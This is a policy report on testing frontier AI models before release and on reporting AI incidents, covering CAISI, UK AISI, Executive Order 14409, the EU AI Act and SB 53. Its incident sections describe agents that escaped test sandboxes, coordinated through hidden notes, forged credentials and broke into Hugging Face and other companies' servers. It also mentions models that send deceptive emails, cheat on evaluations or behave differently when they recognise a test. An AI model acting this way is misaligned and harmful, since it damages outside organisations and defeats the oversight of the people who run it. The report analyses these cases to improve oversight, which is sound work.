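> For Model M, version 2.1, released on 3 November 2026, list every test run since 1 August 2026 of the model's ability to break into a computer network without human help. Include any test that you stopped early or left out of the system card, and explain why. For each test, state who ran it and on what dates, the exact version tested, and how that version differed from the released one. Give the number and type of tasks, the tools and computing budget allowed, the number of attempts at each task, and whether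 safeguards were on. Report the share of tasks the model solved, with a 95% confidence interval and the method used to calculate it, and state the score at which your safety framework requires stronger safeguards. From each test, attach complete records of ten attempts chosen at random. Reply by 15 December 2026.

Officials need to know which version of the model was tested, because the developer may have improved it before release. They also need to know whether safeguards were on. If they were, a low score could mean that the model refused to try, and officials would learn little about what it could do after a jailbreak. The time the model had matters too, since one that fails in ten minutes may succeed if given ten hours. If officials ask for every test, the company can't choose only the most reassuring ones.

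The confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the score. If the model solved 30 of 50 tasks, its score is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%. If the framework requires stronger safeguards at 70%, the company cannot rule out that the model has reached that level. If the model solved 300 of 500 similar, independent tasks, the interval would narrow to about 56–64%, and the company could be more confident that the model was below the threshold.

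Regulators can check a company's claims more easily if they ask for specific test results and records of the model's attempts. If the company reports that version 2.1 solved 60% of a named set of tasks, someone with access to that version can run the tasks again. If it says only that it tests "extensively", a fine for misleading information is little threat, because the claim is too vague to prove false. Specific requests take more work to answer, but the regulator can limit that work by asking only about the most dangerous abilities. It should also keep the attempt records confidential, since they could help an attacker.

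## Testing models before release

Officials who run their own tests on a model don't have to rely on the developer's account of it. If they test before release, the developer still has time to fix the problems they find. But officials need skilled staff and a few weeks with the right version of the model, and even then, finding no problems may be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

### How a government test works

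Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in six weeks, and a testing body wants to know how much the model would help someone break into a company's network. The two sides first agree on which version to test, the dates, who may see the results and whether the testers may publish them. They also need a rule for changes to the model, because the developer will probably keep training it and adjusting its filters until shortly before the launch. Without one, the testers may spend a month on a version that the developer never releases.

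The developer and the government both have to protect the model during testing. Someone who stole its unreleased weights could run the model without its safeguards, so testers can work through a programming interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The government also has to protect its own secrets, so a test built on classified knowledge of weapons may have to run on a government system that the developer's staff cannot see into. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for this, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

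Testers also have to protect people outside the test from the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in which the institute gave agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. Some agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A sealed network would have been safer, but less like the conditions in which a criminal would use the model. Testers should have to justify each way in which a test departs from a sealed network.

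No team can test for everything in a few weeks, so officials choose the threats that matter most. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, concentrates on what it calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Testers then turn each threat into tasks with a clear result. In a hacking test, they can hide a string of text on a protected machine, which the model can obtain only by breaking in. Biological threats are harder to test because nobody will build a dangerous virus to find out whether the model's advice works. Testers have to use written questions or harmless laboratory tasks instead, and they disagree about how well these show what the model could help someone do.

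Ideally, the developer gives testers both a version of the model without safeguards, which shows what the model can do, and the version meant for release, which shows how hard it is to make the model do it. Testers who have only the release version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability, while those who have only the version without safeguards may warn about an ability that customers cannot reach. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. For an open-weight model, the version without safeguards matters most because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

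During the test, the team tries to get the model's best performance by giving it suitable tools, trying different instructions and letting it work for a long time. Specialists call this elicitation, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) points out that it takes experimentation. Evaluators also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it failed because a question was badly written, or succeeded by brute force. Scores can be too high as well as too low, and CAISI has written about agents that cheat on evaluations.

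A model's test score is hard to interpret without a comparison. If the new model completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks and a freely downloadable model completes 11, delaying the new one would achieve little. If the free model completes only two, the case for delay is much stronger. Testers can also compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. Active Site's laboratory trial did this with novices, but it took eight weeks, which is longer than most developers would wait.

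The testers report serious flaws to the developer immediately and privately, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce them. After the fix, they repeat the original attack and try variations on it, because a filter that blocks one wording may miss another. They should also check that the filter still lets legitimate users work and, if the developer changed the model itself, repeat the main tests of its abilities. The developer then decides whether to launch, unless the law gives that decision to someone else.

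### What recent tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes more of its results than CAISI does. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model has to find hidden text by exploiting one or a few weaknesses. The harder tests are cyber ranges, mock networks in which a model has to chain many steps together. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models in the capture-the-flag challenges and did much better in the cyber ranges. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that it was the first AI system to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

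A month later, UK AISI tested a later saved version of the same model. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, this version completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts at each, these success rates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of about 26% to 88% for the first range and 7% to 65% for the second. Still, a few successes are enough to show that the model has the ability, and an attacker who fails can usually try again.

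Quinn reported that UK AISI's first evaluation of Mythos Preview could not show whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the networks it broke into were vulnerable.

UK AISI also tracks how fast these abilities grow by measuring the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. That revision raises the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. UK AISI doesn't know whether this is a lasting change, and calls its evaluations "an imperfect measure" of real-world impact. It shares the findings with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses,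 so a test can be useful even if the developer changes nothing.

Tests of safeguards lead more directly to changes in the product. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. CAISI combined them with a way of hijacking the agent and could take over the computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed some of its filters and product settings in response.

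According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the more recent system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported findings to the companies and to other agencies in confidence, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Most of the CAISI tests published in detail are of Chinese models. In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI used a common jailbreak on each model and then made overtly malicious requests. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI needed no agreement with the company to run the test. But CAISI had no chance to get anything fixed before release, and the result was mainly a warning to customers.

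### CAISI's agreements, money and independence

When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is a respectable number for a small office, but it includes tests done after release, and NIST does not report how long the tests took or how many led to a fix. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Meta had not signed an agreement by late June, when the White House was pressing it to do so (Hale 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

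CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before. IFP puts the centre's funding at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, which would pay for basic tests of new American and foreign models but little work with industry or allies. Doing everything in the administration's AI plan would cost about $84 million. The two largest items in that estimate are $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field.

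The president's 2027 budget request would give CAISI $27 million, close to the minimal version, but the administration prepared the request before Mythos Preview appeared. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

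Even with more money, CAISI could be told not to publish its findings. In June, administration officials told it to pause its public reports while they carried out Trump's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected within weeks, partly because CAISI's work had exposed risks in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The pause was not total, since NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released a week after the Journal's story.

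The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The White House removed the centre's director in April after four days in the job, and his successor resigned within months. At the end of September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

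ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) sets out the dispute over this move. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that the centre would gain influence and perhaps money by being closer to the president. More influence would help, since Transformer found that the centre had played only a peripheral part in the government's decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June. But the centre will find it hard to convince the public that a model is safe if its findings pass through the White House before anyone else sees them. Publishing a summary of each test by a fixed date would allow it to have both influence and public trust.

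### The voluntary review in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the June order gave officials 60 days to build a testing system for models with advanced cyber capabilities. It put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge, and required them only to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. According to the Journal's sources, some officials believed that the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

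In the first part of the system, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to designate covered frontier models. Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its model scored.

The second part, the voluntary framework, gives developers three options. They can ask the government whether a model under development would qualify. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. And they can work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

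In the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before release to these other trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as coming before public release. A developer that wants partners to have a model on 1 September and the public to have it on 1 October might therefore give officials access at the start of August. Thirty days is the maximum, and an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. The order doesn't set a minimum or specify what happens if testers find a problem on the last day.

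Section 3(c), which bars compulsory licensing, protects developers less than it seems to because it limits only what officials can do under Section 3. It does not affect other powers, such as export controls. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that thought the review unfair or too slow could only complain or withdraw.

The government's role in choosing who gets early access may matter as much as the tests. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of early users would now need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases".

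### A finished framework that nobody published

On Monday 3 August, the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline, but would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling'*. Only companies that take part in the process get the details.

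The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, an official argued that the government did not have to share a document widely just because it was unclassified. The administration has not given a fuller defence, but it could point out that publishing the framework might help thieves, since it covers how the government will store unreleased models and guard against disloyal staff. Companies may also speak more frankly about their models' weaknesses if the terms of those discussions are private, and officials can correct an untried process more easily when not every change makes news.

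On 9 September, ARI (2026) and 27 other groups from across the political spectrum, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework, though they accepted that he might have to withhold some parts. They argued that the government was gaining early access to a powerful technology, along with the power to restrict everyone else's access, under rules that outsiders could not examine. Congress was also trying to write a law on the same subject without seeing how the existing process worked. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds that, judging by leaks, the framework seemed to leave out many core AI safety concerns.

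The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the developers for money. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. An extra assessor would take time out of a 30-day window, but it could check the benchmark before any model arrives.

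The critics have the stronger argument for publishing most of the document. Officials can keep the security arrangements secret and still disclose what a developer receives at the end of a review and how a hospital can apply for early access. Publishing these rules would also let a company check whether officials were treating it the same way as its competitors.

### Which government tests first

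In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials see new models before UK AISI did. The order already favoured this sequence, because its 30-day preview comes before release to any other trusted partner. According to Axios, it was unclear in August whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order's exclusive preview as part of a shift in which decisions about access to AI move out of open politics.

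The American request has some logic, since the companies are under US jurisdiction and American agencies might find a weakness in their own networks that they want to fix before even a close ally hears of it. But if testers take turns, either the launch is delayed or the second tester gets less time. Here the second tester would have more money, more staff and a longer public list of flaws found.

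Two teams are also likely to find more flaws than one team, because they use different methods. If each team independently found 60% of the flaws in a model, together they would find 84%. Real teams' findings overlap more than that, but a second team would usually find some flaws the first had missed. CAISI and UK AISI already have a memorandum on sharing research and testing. They could test the same version at the same time and withhold only the results that involve national secrets. If the White House insists on testing first, it should at least set a short time limit, so that a delay in Washington does not use up the whole period before launch.

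### Compulsory tests in the EU and China

The EU's AI Office can test a model without the developer's consent. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the office to check whether a provider is complying with the Act when the information the provider supplied under Article 91 is not enough. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from the scientific panel, even if it does not suspect a breach.

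The office first consults the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then talk to the company informally about the company's own tests and safeguards before the Commission makes a formal request, as it can under Article 91. The Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code. It may also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, which helps if its own staff lack the skills.

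This right is stronger than any that CAISI or UK AISI has, but the developer can release a model without waiting for an evaluation, and the Commission doesn't have to carry one out. The article also doesn't mention versions without safeguards. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" covers them, while a developer might reply that the Act lets officials examine its model but not order a new version. The Commission should ideally settle this in its detailed rules on evaluations, before it urgently needs an answer.

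Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

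The limit on needless refusals is a good idea that other governments could copy. But much of the assessment concerns political content, and the test covers what a service will say more than what the model could do without its filters. The measures also leave out models that a company doesn't offer to the public. A pass rate of 90% would be far too low for dangerous abilities, since it allows 100 bad answers in every 1,000.

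### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers try 300 times to get dangerous instructions out of a model and fail every time. It is tempting to conclude that the safeguards work. But if the true chance of failure on each independent attempt is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

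**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%**

A model whose safeguards fail once in every hundred attempts would still get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. When no trial fails, testers can divide 3 by the number of trials to get an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence.

| Independent trials, none failed | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
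|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is and how often people make such requests. At a million requests a year, the model would give 10,000 harmful answers. That might be tolerable for crude insults, but not for instructions that could help start an epidemic.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers used 30 different prompts and repeated each ten times, the repeats may add little information, because a filter that blocks a prompt once will probably block it again. In the worst case, they have only 30 independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 10%. Readers can't tell whether this happened if the report gives only the total number of attempts.

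Attackers search deliberately for prompts that work. One person may spend weeks looking for a single jailbreak, then share it with thousands of others, for whom it works nearly every time. If 300 ordinary attempts all fail, officials learn almost nothing about whether such a jailbreak exists. To judge that, they need to know how skilled the testers were, how many hours they spent and how much they knew about the safeguards.

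Tests of ability have a similar weakness. A low score may reflect poor tools or too little time, and someone may get much more out of the model after release. Reassuring results can also become outdated quickly. A later version of Mythos Preview solved UK AISI's second range only a month after the first evaluation. A 30-day review may be long enough to run existing tests, but probably not to design new ones for an unfamiliar ability.

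Test results can be misleading if a model can tell a test from real use. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, 3,000 trials without harmful behaviour are no better evidence of how it will behave in real use than 300, because they all measure its behaviour under test. Testers can make the tasks look more like ordinary work, read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and compare its behaviour in obvious and disguised tests. These checks can reveal that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but if they find no difference, the model may have recognised the disguised tests too.

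Bad results are easier to interpret than clean ones. If testers can repeat a jailbreak, the developer knows the flaw is real and can start work on it the same day. When testers find no problems, officials should ask them for the highest failure rate consistent with that result, how much effort they put in and which threats they did not test. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has said that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). He wants countries to strengthen their defences as well, so that a dangerous ability the testers missed does less damage when someone finds it.

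## Reporting incidents and coordinating with officials

Tests before release will miss some problems, so officials also need to hear quickly when something goes wrong. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems during evaluations. All three companies are based in California, yet none of the cases met the state's definition of an incident that a developer must report.

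### Incidents and near misses

For reporting purposes, an incident is an event in which a model, or someone misusing or stealing it, causes harm or gains access to something that should have been off limits. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but didn't, because a safeguard worked or somebody noticed in time. For example, it is a near miss if an agent looks for a way out of its test environment and finds every route blocked, but it becomes an incident if the agent gets out and logs in to a stranger's server, even if it takes nothing.

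The law can be much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

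This law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. So the first three definitions apply only after someone has been hurt or damage has exceeded $1 billion, and only the fourth can cover a warning sign. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it until someone was injured. The law's whistleblower section is broader because it also counts a theft of weights that damages property.

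New York's RAISE Act copies the four definitions. The EU's AI Act has its own definitions, and the EU's code of practice adds reporting deadlines for the companies that signed it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Reportable events | The four kinds above | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment; the code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
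| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
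| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Under the code, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

Both states also require a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois has enacted an incident reporting requirement too, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

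New York's deadline is better than California's because it is shorter and harder to put off. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay its report by waiting to reach a formal conclusion. But developers only have to report the same rare events as in California. Another gap in both states is that smaller frontier developers have to report incidents but face no fine if they don't.

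### How models got out of their tests

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models in environments meant to keep agents off the internet and, often, apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents began leaving one another notes in shared software and used it to reach the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the notes or understand their significance.

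On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared software. The security team opened an incident the next day, fixed the security holes it knew about and let the evaluations resume. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board. Many of them were stuck on a hard hacking test, so they looked for the answers elsewhere. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

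Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day the company realised that its agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face and announced this publicly on 21 July. The day before the announcement, OpenAI had described a smaller case, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

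Anthropic made its first disclosure about a week later. By the end of September it had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Meta followed with its own disclosure in the first week of August. Nolan writes that a contractor called Irregular had set up a test wrongly, which gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access. The model found a weakness in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes. Irregular said the same kind of mistake lay behind Anthropic's disclosure the week before, and stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. That distinction matters for prevention, because a developer can check a contractor's settings more easily than it can anticipate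 an unknown escape route, but it makes no difference to the company whose systems the model entered.

Nolan gives the date Meta disclosed the breach but not the date Meta discovered it. Reporting deadlines run from discovery, so outsiders who know only the disclosure date can't tell whether a company reported promptly.

### Which duties applied

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California considered the Hugging Face hack to be below SB 53's reporting threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the Anthropic and Meta cases did not trigger the law either. Nobody was hurt, and nobody has shown damage near $1 billion. The fourth definition comes closest to the OpenAI case, because the agents forged administrator credentials to get past the company's controls. But officials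 would have had to show that this was deception aimed at the developer, and that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe as large as those the law covers.

The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its identical definition would probably have led to the same result. Britain has no mandatory reporting, which is one of the gaps the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants closed.

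The European position is less clear. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so it could argue that the AI Act did not apply. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release on 9 July. Its agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Officials would still have to match the event to one of the Act's kinds of harm, although it fits the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches well. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. If the code's five-day deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July to report to the AI Office. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so only the Act's vaguer requirement to report "without undue delay" could apply to it. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their cases.

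Other laws require the victim to report the incident. Under EU data protection law, for instance, an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator. But the victim may not know that an AI was involved, let alone whose AI it was.

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have created a wider rule. It would have required a report within 72 hours if an event, such as a model acting on its own or a critical failure of its controls, demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm. The Hugging Face case might well have qualified. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that the governor should have signed SB 1047.

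In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Constantin reports that OpenAI would define a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in. It might not cover Meta's case, if the model changed another company's systems without accessing anything confidential. It would also leave out the 956 secrets, because they belonged to OpenAI.

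A better rule would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, escapes its test environment or gets past the developer's own security, and whenever someone steals a frontier model's weights. The duty to report should not depend on proof of injury. The rule should also state that developers must report cases they learn of from contractors or outside testers. Models can also escape during tests run by others, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's July test. According to Nolan, the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They included setting up fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails.

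### What a good report contains

California and New York ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. That is enough to open a file but not to warn anyone else. A useful first report would also give:

- the exact model, the safeguards that were switched on and who was running it
- the people and systems affected, and whether anyone has told them
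- when someone first saw a sign of trouble, and when the company recognised it as an incident
- how the model got out, or how a user got past its safeguards, including any software flaw that other organisations may share
- what the company has done so far, what it does not yet know and when it will report again

The fourth item often helps other developers most. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. In response, another developer could check its own tests for impossible tasks and give agents a safe way to give up.

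First reports will contain gaps and mistakes. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that its agents had also used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services. The full technical report came out on 26 August, along with an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems. Regulators should expect this sequence and require a report at each stage, as the EU's code does. If they punish honest errors in a first report, companies will delay reporting until their lawyers are certain.

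Reports in both states are exempt from public-records laws, which makes it easier for companies to be frank. The public will get only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. Three developers' models broke into other people's systems during the year that California's first summary will cover, but because of SB 53's definition of an incident, the summary could record few incidents or none.

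### How to tell when reporting is failing

If officials keep learning of incidents from victims, journalists or employees rather than from developers, the developers are not reporting enough. California and New York let members of the public report incidents, which gives officials a second source. It is also suspicious if a developer that runs huge numbers of agents never reports a near miss while similar companies report many. That developer may have better controls or weaker monitoring, so officials should ask to see how it looks for escapes.

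Officials need the date of the first warning as well as the date of discovery to tell whether a report is late. OpenAI told the public within a day of linking its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, but about eight weeks after a team first saw agents on the internet in late May. There is no sign that anyone hid the earlier observation, but it did not reach the people who could have acted on it. A duty that depends on what "the company" has discovered gives managers little reason to make sure such observations reach those people. Several reports arriving on the last permitted day would be another warning sign.

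Too many reports can be as bad as too few. Agents try forbidden routes all the time, and if a developer reported each attempt separately, the important reports would be hard to find. Signs of over-reporting include a growing backlog and near-identical reports that lead to no action. The British institute's 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so 19 separate reports would have exaggerated the number of problems and made the pattern harder to see.

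Officials could avoid this by asking for an individual report on every real escape or break-in, and a monthly count of blocked attempts, grouped by type, which they would check for trends. OpenAI later found that its agents had tried to probe their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs that led to the research model. Monthly counts showing that rise might have prompted questions before July.

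### Staying in contact

An official who has never spoken to a developer's security team will lose time in an emergency finding out whom to call. Under the RAISE Act, each large developer must give New York contact details for a primary contact and two substitutes who are responsible for answering government inquiries (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). This rule is sensible and costs companies little. Companies need similar contacts in government, including an official who answers on weekends.

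Victims also need a public body they can ask for help in finding the source of an attack. OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If a public body had been able to ask every large developer at once whether the attack came from its systems, one of them might have found the answer sooner. Developers could answer only if they kept good enough logs.

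Regular contact also lets officials prepare for new models. Executive Order 14409 and the EU's compute rule already provide for some early notice. The most useful notice would give a likely release date, the abilities the developer expects to improve most, and the tests it plans. Testers could then schedule staff, and agencies could warn hospitals or power companies if the model was likely to be good at hacking. Release dates can change, so developers should be able to revise a notice without penalty.

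Companies and governments each know things about attackers that the other does not. A developer can see that a user is asking for help with a break-in, while an intelligence agency may know that the user's account belongs to a foreign military unit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers set up in 2023, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Information sharing should cover attack patterns and technical clues rather than customers' conversations, to protect privacy and to prevent officials from getting around the usual limits on searches.

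Joint exercises test whether the arrangements work. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran two exercises on AI security incidents with companies in 2024 and used them to develop a playbook on sharing information, which it published in January 2025. A realistic exercise now would start with a call from a company that had been hacked by an unidentified AI agent. Participants would have to find the developer, stop the agent, preserve its records and decide whom to warn, preferably while a key person was unavailable.

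Executive Order 14409 also deals with software flaws that models discover. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scans for weaknesses so that several teams do not search the same software or mistake one another for attackers. It also has to confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute patches.

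The OpenAI case shows why this could be useful. Its agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a commercial product, and OpenAI told the maker. Other companies use the same product, perhaps in their own test environments. A clearinghouse could warn them confidentially while the maker prepares a fix.

Collecting such information is risky because a list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a spy or a criminal. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American systems and exploits flaws in foreign ones. Companies will be more willing to contribute if the government promises to report every flaw to the software's maker by a fixed date, with rare and recorded exceptions. The clearinghouse handles weaknesses in software, so reports of escaped models would need to go somewhere else.

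No country has a complete view of incidents that cross borders. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The text sets no deadlines, and an alert that reaches Ottawa three weeks after it reaches Paris will help few people there. The signatories could make the promise more useful by agreeing on a definition of a serious incident and a short common form for reporting one.

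### The danger of getting too close

Officials who speak to the same few companies every week may come to see the problem as those companies do, and the companies can then shape the rules that will bind them. Companies openly sought this role in 2026. In September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could address cybersecurity risks and prevent a "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). Later that month, six companies signed an accord with President Trump, agreeing to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Mascellino reports that Trump told journalists AI firms should police themselves.

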